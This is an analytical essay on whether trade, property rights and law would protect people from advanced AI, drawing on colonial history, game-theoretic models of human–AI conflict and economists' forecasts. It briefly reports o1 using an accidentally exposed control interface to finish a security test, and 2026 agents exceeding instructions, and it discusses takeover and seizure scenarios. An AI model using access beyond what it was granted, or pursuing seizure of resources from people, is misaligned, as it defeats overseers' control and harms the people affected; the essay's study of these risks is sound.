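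Customers can also reward safety by rejecting AI that misbehaves, as they would reject a careless airline. But choosing a careful airline makes a passenger safer, while buying from a careful AI company leaves the customer as exposed as everyone else to a catastrophe caused by a careless one. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for protection against the largest risks, and a company that provides it anyway pays for a benefit its rivals share.

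## Law, property and the choice between trading and taking

Fines, insurance and damages work only on parties that a court can force to pay. Ricardo's argument that trade makes both countries better off similarly assumes that either could turn down a bad offer and keep its own land, tools and workers. This condition is easy to miss because ordinary markets nearly always meet it.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a case where that assumption fails. A dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders people there to make wine or cloth. The dictator should still give each job to whoever has a comparative advantage in it, because that produces the most. But how well the Portuguese live now depends on what the dictator wants. Before the conquest, they could refuse to trade and live on what they made themselves, but now anyone who disobeys dies.

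### When taking pays better than trading

A stronger party that cares only about its own wealth will trade with a weaker one if

*G* + *C* > *R*

where *G* is what it gains from trading, *C* is the expected cost of seizing the weaker party's resources, and *R* is what those resources would be worth to it. The cost of seizure includes weapons, damage and the risk of defeat. Comparative advantage implies only that *G* is above zero, so it can't settle the question alone.

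Suppose a country has land worth $100 billion to its neighbour, and trade between them is worth $50 billion to the neighbour over the long run. If the neighbour attacked and lost, it would forfeit $100 billion of its own property. The table shows the neighbour's choice between trading and attacking as it grows stronger.

| Neighbour's strength | Chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Land ruined | Expected return from seizure | Better choice |
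|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | $20 billion | 20% | –$30 billion | Trade |
| Stronger | 90% | $20 billion | 20% | $42 billion | Trade |
| Much stronger | 99% | $5 billion | 10% | $83 billion | Seizure |
| Overwhelming | 100% | $0 | 0% | $100 billion | Seizure |

The neighbour has a 90 per cent chance of winning land worth $80 billion after the damage, so it expects $72 billion. Subtracting $20 billion for the fighting and $10 billion for the risk of defeat leaves $42 billion. The expected cost of seizure is therefore $58 billion, and *G* + *C* is $108 billion, just enough to make trade the better choice. When the neighbour becomes much stronger, the weaker country still has as much to sell as before, but attacking it costs much less. Once the neighbour's strength is overwhelming, trade is the better choice only if it is worth more than the land itself.

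Conquest may not end the gains from trade, because a conqueror sometimes takes both land and labour. If the neighbour with a 90 per cent chance of winning could force people to go on producing half of what trade was worth, seizure would return $64.5 billion, more than trade would. The calculation shows that trade gives people little protection from an AI that does not care about them, though it does not apply to one that does.

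### Lawful capitalism and its limits

Hanson expects AI to lose a lot if it tries to take what it wants. His forecast, which Cowen quotes in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*, is that change will be rapid but mostly gradual, and that the best AI in each area will have many competitors of similar ability. He expects law and competition to push suppliers to make their AI behave lawfully. He accepts that firms will sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, or harm everyone a little through pollution, but he expects such cases to be rare.

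Property rights, meaning enforced rules on who may use, sell or keep a resource, already protect weak owners from strong neighbours. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive notes that Amazon does not seize the stock of someone selling ice cream on a beach. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a civil war. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but guive thinks the main reason is that every other owner in America would fear that their property would be taken next. People would stop investing, and there would be less to buy with the stolen money. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. The economy, already damaged by war, collapsed, and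 Lenin soon retreated from these policies.

If this argument is right, people could keep their property even after their labour had lost all value. As Hanson told Yudkowsky, AI systems that robbed people would endanger their own property too. This makes the argument stronger than one based on trade alone, which protects people only while they have something to sell.

However, this works only if no party can defeat everyone else. A superintelligence stronger than the rest of the world combined would have no reason to fear that its own property would be taken next, and if it could build everything it wanted, it would not need other people to invest. guive concedes this. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips, at 5 to 10 per cent. Otherwise, he expects AI to enter the economy gradually.

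The argument would also fail if AI systems agreed to rob only people, like the European agreement over African land. guive doubts that AI systems would coordinate well enough, and asks why they would draw the line between AI and people when mixed groups of both might form. Older AI systems would have reason to oppose a rule that the productive may rob the obsolete, because it would threaten them as soon as newer ones overtook them. They would face no such threat from a rule that only AI may own property, which would also be easy to apply.

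Hanson's forecast also requires AI to obey rules where enforcement is weak, and current systems do not always do so. Yudkowsky describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found a control interface that the testers had accidentally left open, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy reveal the text.

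In 2026, developers disclosed more serious cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including the break-in at Hugging Face. These cases are good evidence that agents will sometimes use whatever access they find. They support few conclusions about superintelligence, because the agents were much weaker than the institutions around them, had no property or legal standing to lose, and never faced a real choice between trading with people and overpowering them.

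### What happened to Native Americans

The best evidence on contests between very unequal parties comes from colonial history. Yudkowsky uses the dispossession of Native Americans as a precedent, arguing that their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that Ricardo's theory implies Europeans could have grown richer through peaceful trade, but doesn't rule out that they could have grown richer still by taking the land.

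According to the Independent Institute, the fur trade was profitable, war was expensive, and trade and cooperation were much more common than violence in the first half of the nineteenth century. By the twentieth century, payments for Native American land had reached about $800 million.

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, tried to explain why this changed. Their model resembles the condition above in that each side fights or bargains depending on the relative cost. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change slightly later. It reports far more treaties than battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and more battles than treaties over the next three decades.

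One explanation is that bargaining became harder as settlers moved west. Eastern tribes mostly farmed, and neighbouring tribes recognised their land, so settlers knew whom to pay. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the tribes of the Great Plains followed the bison and found it harder to enforce claims to particular land. Their claims were less clear, which made deals harder to reach.

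People who wanted land also came to bear less of the cost of fighting for it. Early settlers had to fight for themselves or call on a local militia. A standing army moved most of the cost to taxpayers and created officers whose careers and budgets depended on wars. *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (Birzer, 2017) reports the book's estimates that the Mexican War of the 1840s led to almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War to about 25 more. Railways and a rush of settlers arrived in the same decades, so a rise in battles after each war does not prove that the army caused it. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that seizure can become more common even when the country as a whole loses from it.

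Counting treaties as peaceful trade makes the early period look better than it was. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had taken up the kind of farming that President Jefferson recommended. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government still drove them out to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died. It took their land under an 1835 treaty that only a minority faction had signed, so this way of counting treats the largest loss in Cherokee history as peaceful trade.

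guive argues that the policy was not even in American interests, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. He attributes it to racist ideology and a failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. That may be true, but the settlers who got the land did not bear most of those costs. *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis on treaty terms, likewise finds that the government acquired land mainly by purchase early in the century and later by force. Even a purchase is not free exchange if the seller expects to lose the land anyway.

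Other conquerors took less. Some Indian royal houses kept their land under British rule and held it until 1948. In Tasmania, by contrast, European settlers killed much of the native population in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal settlement. guive concludes that seizure is most likely when a much more powerful society arrives suddenly, and least likely when the two sides have time to form joint institutions.

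What the conquerors wanted probably mattered too. British rulers in India wanted revenue, which they could get only if Indians kept working, whereas settlers in Tasmania and America wanted land they could work themselves. An AI that could do all human work would be more like the settlers.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, draws a different lesson from colonialism. He calls the cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent for an unlikely but catastrophic outcome of AI. In his scenario, the danger is that the people who control AI might use it to dominate everyone else. He emphasises that colonialism did damage through alienation and disruptive technology as well as theft. People who compete with AI might similarly invest less in learning, and have fewer successful people to learn from, until they became unproductive even at work where they had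 a comparative advantage.

This mechanism is speculative, but it would weaken any protection that depends on trade, because people's loss of skills would shrink the gains from trade while AI made seizure easier. Carvalho's main remedies are competition policy, to stop a few companies from controlling most of the economy, and changes to political institutions.

### Would peace pay if AI could own property?

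*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using trade to prevent a war between people and AI. It considers a misaligned AI that can plan, has roughly human abilities, and might win a conflict with people but could not be sure of winning. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals differed from the company's would therefore have reason to disable people first, and people who knew this would have reason to act before it did.

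The table gives the payoffs in their model, which are invented numbers. Trade becomes possible only if the AI has legal rights.

| What people do | What the AI does | Payoffs without AI rights | Payoffs with AI rights and repeated trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacks | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Attack | Does not attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| Do not attack | Attacks | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 0, AI 5,000 |
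| Do not attack | Does not attack | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, people do better by attacking, whether or not the AI attacks. Attacking gets them 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 1,000, when each would have gotten 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

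A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner could destroy the court that would enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would work, because the AI would expect people to withdraw the right if they came to fear its growing abilities.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

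This calculation treats later gains as worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But if discounting reduces the value of each successive trade by more than about 0.06 per cent, the total never reaches 5,000, however long trade continues. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 per cent a year if trades happen daily, but less than 1 per cent a year if they happen monthly. Trade therefore has to be frequent, or valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

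Trust matters even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, because a party that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is worth 5,100, each side should trade only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that the other will not attack. That threshold falls to 50 per cent if trade is worth 6,000 and to 10 per cent if it is worth 14,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AI rights early, before it is dangerous, because making that sacrifice would signal that people intend to cooperate.

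There is some evidence that trade encourages peace. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither result involves one side becoming able to do without the other, which is the situation people would face with advanced AI.

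Salib and Goldstein accept that the proposal would fail in that situation. Like Smith, they expect people to have something to sell as long as a shortage of chips limits AI. If energy were the limit instead, an AI would do better to take the world's power supply than to share it. If an AI could win without risk or damage, they say people would die whether or not AIs had rights.

Peace may also leave the weaker side with little. In another of their examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each expects 40 per cent from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI instead has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it expects 76 per cent from war and people expect 4 per cent. The two sides can still avoid war, but people will end up with between 4 and 24 per cent of the world's resources,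 even if they owned everything at the start.

Another objection is that AI systems could use their property to buy weapons, influence or better hardware until they no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights can hardly make war more likely, because their model already predicts war if AI systems have no rights. They accept that rights could make a later war worse, and would deny AI any right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private. Courts could fine an AI that broke these limits, which would punish it only if it had something to lose. They also suggest systems that could disable the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that even an AI that was sure to win would lose a lot by attacking.

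The reply is weaker if war is unlikely to begin with. Developers might align AI, keep it under control, or decide not to build AI that could win a war. Granting AI systems property rights would then give them more power in order to prevent a war that was already unlikely. The rights would also be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein think people would unite to revoke them after a failed AI takeover, but by then the economy might depend on AI workers with good reason to resist.

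guive adds that an AI with a right to its wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to, so companies would have more reason to align it. But a company could also train its AI to hand over everything it earned. The AI would then own nothing, and the threat of losing property would have no effect on it.

### Losing influence by lawful means

People could also lose control of their future without anyone breaking a contract or seizing property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that gradual improvements in AI could end in an existential catastrophe as people lose influence over the economy, culture and government. The argument doesn't require AI to be hostile or to make a sudden leap in ability.

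It starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People use their influence deliberately when they vote or buy things, but they also have influence because little would happen without their work.

Suppose a government raises 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has to take workers' demands seriously. If AI later does nearly all the work and AI companies pay 95 per cent of taxes, the government can ignore a strike but not a threat by those companies to move abroad. Everyone can still vote, but officials now have more reason to please the companies, which can also pay for better lobbying and more persuasive campaigns.

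Carvalho expects this change to undo much of what workers won in the industrial age. In his account, rich countries built welfare states after industrialisation partly to prevent revolution, and those in power also had reason to support public education because they needed skilled workers. If AI and robots replaced both workers and soldiers, those in power would lose both reasons, and Carvalho thinks they would also have no incentive to support a universal income.

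Each step can be legal and even popular. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and a minister follows AI advice because it is usually better. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that changes in one area can reinforce changes in another. For example, companies that depend less on people can use their profits to change the law. Hanson's lawful capitalism would not prevent this, because its courts would enforce whatever laws the legislature passed, including laws that reduced what people owned or could decide.

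*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path from widespread use of AI to people losing their jobs and then being unable to afford basic needs. It classifies the harm as unintentional and caused by many AI systems, so there may be no single dangerous system to switch off. Protection would therefore have to come mostly from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

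*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios because they all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This criticism is fair, because mass unemployment would probably provoke strikes, new laws or unrest long before people became powerless, and any of these could slow AI down. A slow process gives people more chances to respond than a sudden takeover would, but it also gives governments and companies time to become dependent on AI. And if only one country restricted AI, it might fall behind its rivals.

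People might also keep their influence without working. Shareholders and pensioners already do, and Norway has remained a democracy while earning a large part of its income from oil. But it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and many countries that relied on oil earlier in their political development are not democracies. This suggests people should secure part ownership of AI, or a lasting claim on taxes from it, while governments still depend on their work.

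## How economists and safety researchers reason about AI competition

The same history can support opposite forecasts. Norway and other oil states show what can happen when a government stops depending on its citizens' work, but the outcomes differ between them. Anyone who uses past cases to predict competition with AI has to decide which features of those cases matter. Many economists expect patterns that survived earlier upheavals to continue, such as displaced workers finding new jobs. Many safety researchers start from what the new system could do, such as copy itself, and work out the consequences.

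### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about these two methods in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky had said that nothing in the past resembled self-improving AI closely enough for analogy to help. Hanson replied, in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", that people always understand new things by keeping some details and ignoring others, and that the right details to keep depend on the purpose. We need to know that a hammer is heavy and hard to see why it shouldn't be thrown at someone. If we are deciding whether it would look good on a wall, we need its texture and colour instead, and for that purpose it may be a lot like a mask.

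Hanson chose to forecast machine minds with the concepts that economists use to study innovation and growth. Thousands of researchers had tested those concepts over decades. In those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar events, because each suddenly raised the growth rate.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that putting self-improving AI in the same category as farming nearly assumes the conclusion. He distinguished two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died, which works only if Socrates resembles them. The other is to know how the poison's molecules affect the junction between nerves and muscles. If the biochemistry is right, this would support the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

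Forecasts about jobs differ in the same way. Displaced workers have usually found other work, so one can predict that workers displaced by AI will too. Another view is that they found it because machines could not yet do that work. Both views fit the past equally well, and their predictions differ only if AI can do the other work too.

Hanson answered that anyone can invent a theory about causes, so people should test theories on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. For example, if an astronomer proposes a new kind of matter to explain empty regions of space, we should ask where nearby we could find or make some. Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before human intelligence existed, would have predicted its effects. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. His rule may therefore give poor forecasts of very new things,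 but that does not make untested theories reliable.

### How each method goes wrong

Someone who extends a pattern can miss that a condition it depends on no longer holds. In 2008, Yudkowsky had a recent example in the financial models that did not allow for falling house prices. Their users could say the models were standard in the industry, but that did not help them when prices fell.

Historical data can also fit several explanations. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky pointed out that the doubling might depend on the passage of time, on rising investment or on the thinking of human researchers. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because researchers' brains ran at the same speed throughout. But if computers took over the research, chips would keep improving at the old rate under the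 first explanation and improve faster and faster under the third.

Reasoning from the properties of a new system can rest on assumptions that nobody has measured. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and projected when computers would match it. According to Yudkowsky, these calculations implied that human-level AI would arrive by about 2008. Moravec had spent much less effort on the assumptions that an AI would need as much computing power as a brain and that it would appear as soon as the hardware did.

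Hanson illustrated this danger with an imaginary start-up seeking a million dollars. Its founders find that nearly all of their many models of demand predict either failure or billions in profit. They argue that the investment is worthwhile even if the chance of billions is only 0.1 per cent. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models allow it. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so no general law prevents such growth. Both points are correct, but neither establishes how likely such growth is.

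The two men's methods overlapped in practice. Yudkowsky wrongly forecast that AI projects would be unable to share improvements, partly because the AI programs of 2008 shared so little. He had tested his idea on a nearby case, as Hanson advised, but the case later changed. Hanson's own method also leads to a forecast of drastic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few months at some point in the next few centuries. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Extending the trends of the whole of human history gives occasional enormous jumps, rather than the steady growth that comes from extending only the past two centuries.

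Hanson expects AI to develop like earlier technology because he thinks intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that most of the value in tools comes from specialized ones. This argument is weaker now that one general-purpose model can do many kinds of work that once needed separate programs.

### Byrnes's four criticisms of economics teaching

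Byrnes claims in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that economics courses make AGI harder to think about. His first example is the division of production into labour and capital. Students learn to think of capital as equipment and labour as the people who use it. AGI would be manufactured and owned like equipment, but it could learn a new job or start a business like a person. Someone who classes it as capital may never ask what it would do on its own initiative. The economist Jakub Growiec proposes instead dividing production into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, whether a person or a machine supplies them.

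Byrnes also objects to the assumption that markets settle into equilibrium, because he thinks the market for AGI would grow explosively and never settle. A commenter replied that a market can clear at every moment while supply, demand and price keep changing, and that economists have long studied growing economies. The commenter is right, so Byrnes's objection doesn't expose a flaw in the concept of equilibrium. His stronger point is that economists may expect the growth to be slow.

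The same commenter expected shortages of chips and electricity to limit growth, since the scarcest input determines how fast growth can be. Byrnes answered that AGI needs no rare materials, because brains run on sugar, water and oxygen. The example of brains shows that other designs are possible, but not that anyone could switch to them quickly.

The third criticism concerns gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Byrnes argues that life could change radically while GDP grew modestly. For example, if people spend $1 in every $1,000 on a new technology and their use of it grows tenfold in a year, that adds at most about 0.9 per cent to measured output. The commenter accepted that GDP leaves out free goods such as Wikipedia, but thought it would reflect the effects of an AI that transformed many industries. GDP is probably a poor measure of a cheap technology's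 early effects, but a better one once AI is building factories.

Byrnes's last criticism, which he considers the most important, is that economics courses teach trade and neglect violent seizure. He thinks people who know some colonial history, or have only seen films about robots, ask better questions, such as what the AI wants and who has the weapons. Economists such as Anderson and McChesney have studied conquest, but most courses don't start with it.

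The essay's weakest claim is that studying economics causes people to reason worse about AGI. Byrnes gave examples of economists who ignore AGI, but did not compare people before and after they studied economics. He also agreed with commenters that many computer scientists and neuroscientists fail to take AGI seriously, which makes it harder to blame economics. One commenter thought the dispute was really about whether superintelligence is plausible within about a decade. Byrnes replied that he objected only to economists who have never considered AGI, not to those who doubt it will arrive by some date. He also said that next time he would write "worse" instead of "dumber".

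### Assumptions in models of a post-AGI economy

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit criticises economists' research more than their teaching. He describes an economic model as a very complicated world reduced to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but the conclusions depend on what the economist chose to keep. Many models of advanced AI assume that humans are still the owners, institutions are stable and AI remains a tool.

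Economists usually take property rights as given, but owning something often means having your name on an entry in a government or company database. That entry protects you only if the state is able and willing to enforce it. An economic model with secure property therefore includes an unstated forecast about who will hold power.

Economists also usually take people's wants as given, and count people as better off when they get more of what they want. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can change what the child wants, often just by explaining the consequences. If AI could reshape wants so easily, satisfying them would no longer show that the economy was serving people.

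Kulveit uses a calculation to show how such assumptions compound. If an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and fails if any of them is wrong, it applies in only 0.6 per cent of possible futures. But this figure requires the assumptions to be independent. If all ten hold whenever AI remains a tool, the chance that the analysis applies could be as high as 60 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step argument for human extinction.

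The assumptions that Kulveit criticises matter most for economists' reassuring conclusions. A commenter asked a question that tests this criticism well: which published conclusions no longer hold once AI systems can be consumers? The commenter noted that forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share still seem to hold. Restrepo's result that the labour share tends to zero does not depend on who owns the compute, but his reassurance that people would gain from other income does depend on it.

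Growiec agreed with Kulveit and wrote that journals discourage unusual models. He said reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups", editors avoid risk, and publishing papers on transformative AI is "a nightmare". He finds small changes to established models much easier to publish, but thinks they probably produce irrelevant or misleading results. Growiec is one economist with an unconventional framework to promote, but his account offers a plausible reason why published papers might be more cautious than their authors' views.

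### What economists gain from models

The economists' best reply is that verbal arguments also contain assumptions, which are harder to find. This is why Cowen asked for a model of doom. In the model Ely and Szentes supplied, the result depended on how monitoring errors are distributed, which readers of Hendrycks's verbal argument had no reason to consider.

A model's assumptions are not always obvious, however. Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise annual productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points. Byrnes complains that the calculation assumes, without discussion, that no new technique will go far beyond existing language models within ten years. Because Acemoglu published the calculation, a critic can change that assumption and see how the result differs, which is not possible with most predictions of catastrophe.

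Economists can also point to failed predictions of permanent mass unemployment. In 1964, a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Lyndon Johnson that automation would break the link between jobs and income. American unemployment fell from about 5 per cent that year to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when mass unemployment will arrive. They are weaker evidence about whether AGI would cause it, because the computers of the 1960s could not do most of the jobs that workers moved into.

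### The same questions for economists and AI specialists

The largest direct comparison of the two groups suggests that they disagree less than they appear to in their public arguments. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts between October 2025 and February 2026. About half the AI experts worked in industry and half in policy. The researchers also surveyed 38 "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

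Respondents estimated the chances of three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's average estimate of the chance of moderate or rapid progress and its median economic forecasts.

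| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

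GDP was growing at about 2.4 per cent a year when the survey began, and 62.6 per cent of adults were working or seeking work in early 2025. Even with rapid progress, neither group's median forecast came close to the explosion that Byrnes expects. If progress was rapid, the AI experts expected workers' share of income to fall from 55 per cent to 40 per cent by 2050, while economists expected it to fall to 45 per cent.

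Economists' written reasons came mostly from history, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 per cent. They were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their typical forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that between 45.5 and 61 per cent of adults would be working or seeking work in 2050.

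Differences within each group were larger than those between groups. The middle half of economists and the middle half of AI experts both put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement over how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 per cent of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement over how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty.

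This suggests that economists would still disagree about the effects of AI even if they agreed about what it will be able to do. But the second figure is small partly because the economists believe that even rapid progress would change growth only modestly, so disagreeing about which scenario will happen has little effect on their growth forecasts. Two people who accept the rapid scenario may also have quite different AI systems in mind.

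The survey has other limits as a test of the wider dispute. Only about 3 per cent of the experts contacted completed it, and the AI experts were not specifically safety researchers. The main forecasts concerned growth, work and wealth, not survival or political control. The survey also displayed past data prominently, which may have pulled answers towards historical trends.

The scenario question also asked which description a panel of experts would judge the best match, so the answers were partly predictions of other people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report on another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), because of this kind of wording, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's specialists answer questions repeatedly over three years. In February 2026 they gave rapid progress a higher chance than Karger's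 respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### Disagreement within each profession

Economists make some of the alarming arguments too. In most versions of Ely and Szentes's model, people end up with nothing. Growiec, a professor of economics, calls himself a doomer. The Stanford economist Chad Jones asked in a 2025 seminar whether society is massively underinvesting in reducing the dangers of AI, including existential risk (Hoover Institution, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, 2025). Trammell and Korinek (2020) don't predict business as usual, and in its subtitle they describe *Economic growth under transformative AI* as a guide to a "vast range of possibilities" for growth and wages.

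Not all AI specialists expect a sudden break. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, and the AI experts in Karger's survey gave slow progress a 38 per cent chance on average. A press article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger reported that in 2026 most economists still saw little sign of AI disrupting the job market, but were starting to take the possibility seriously and worried that policymakers were not ready.
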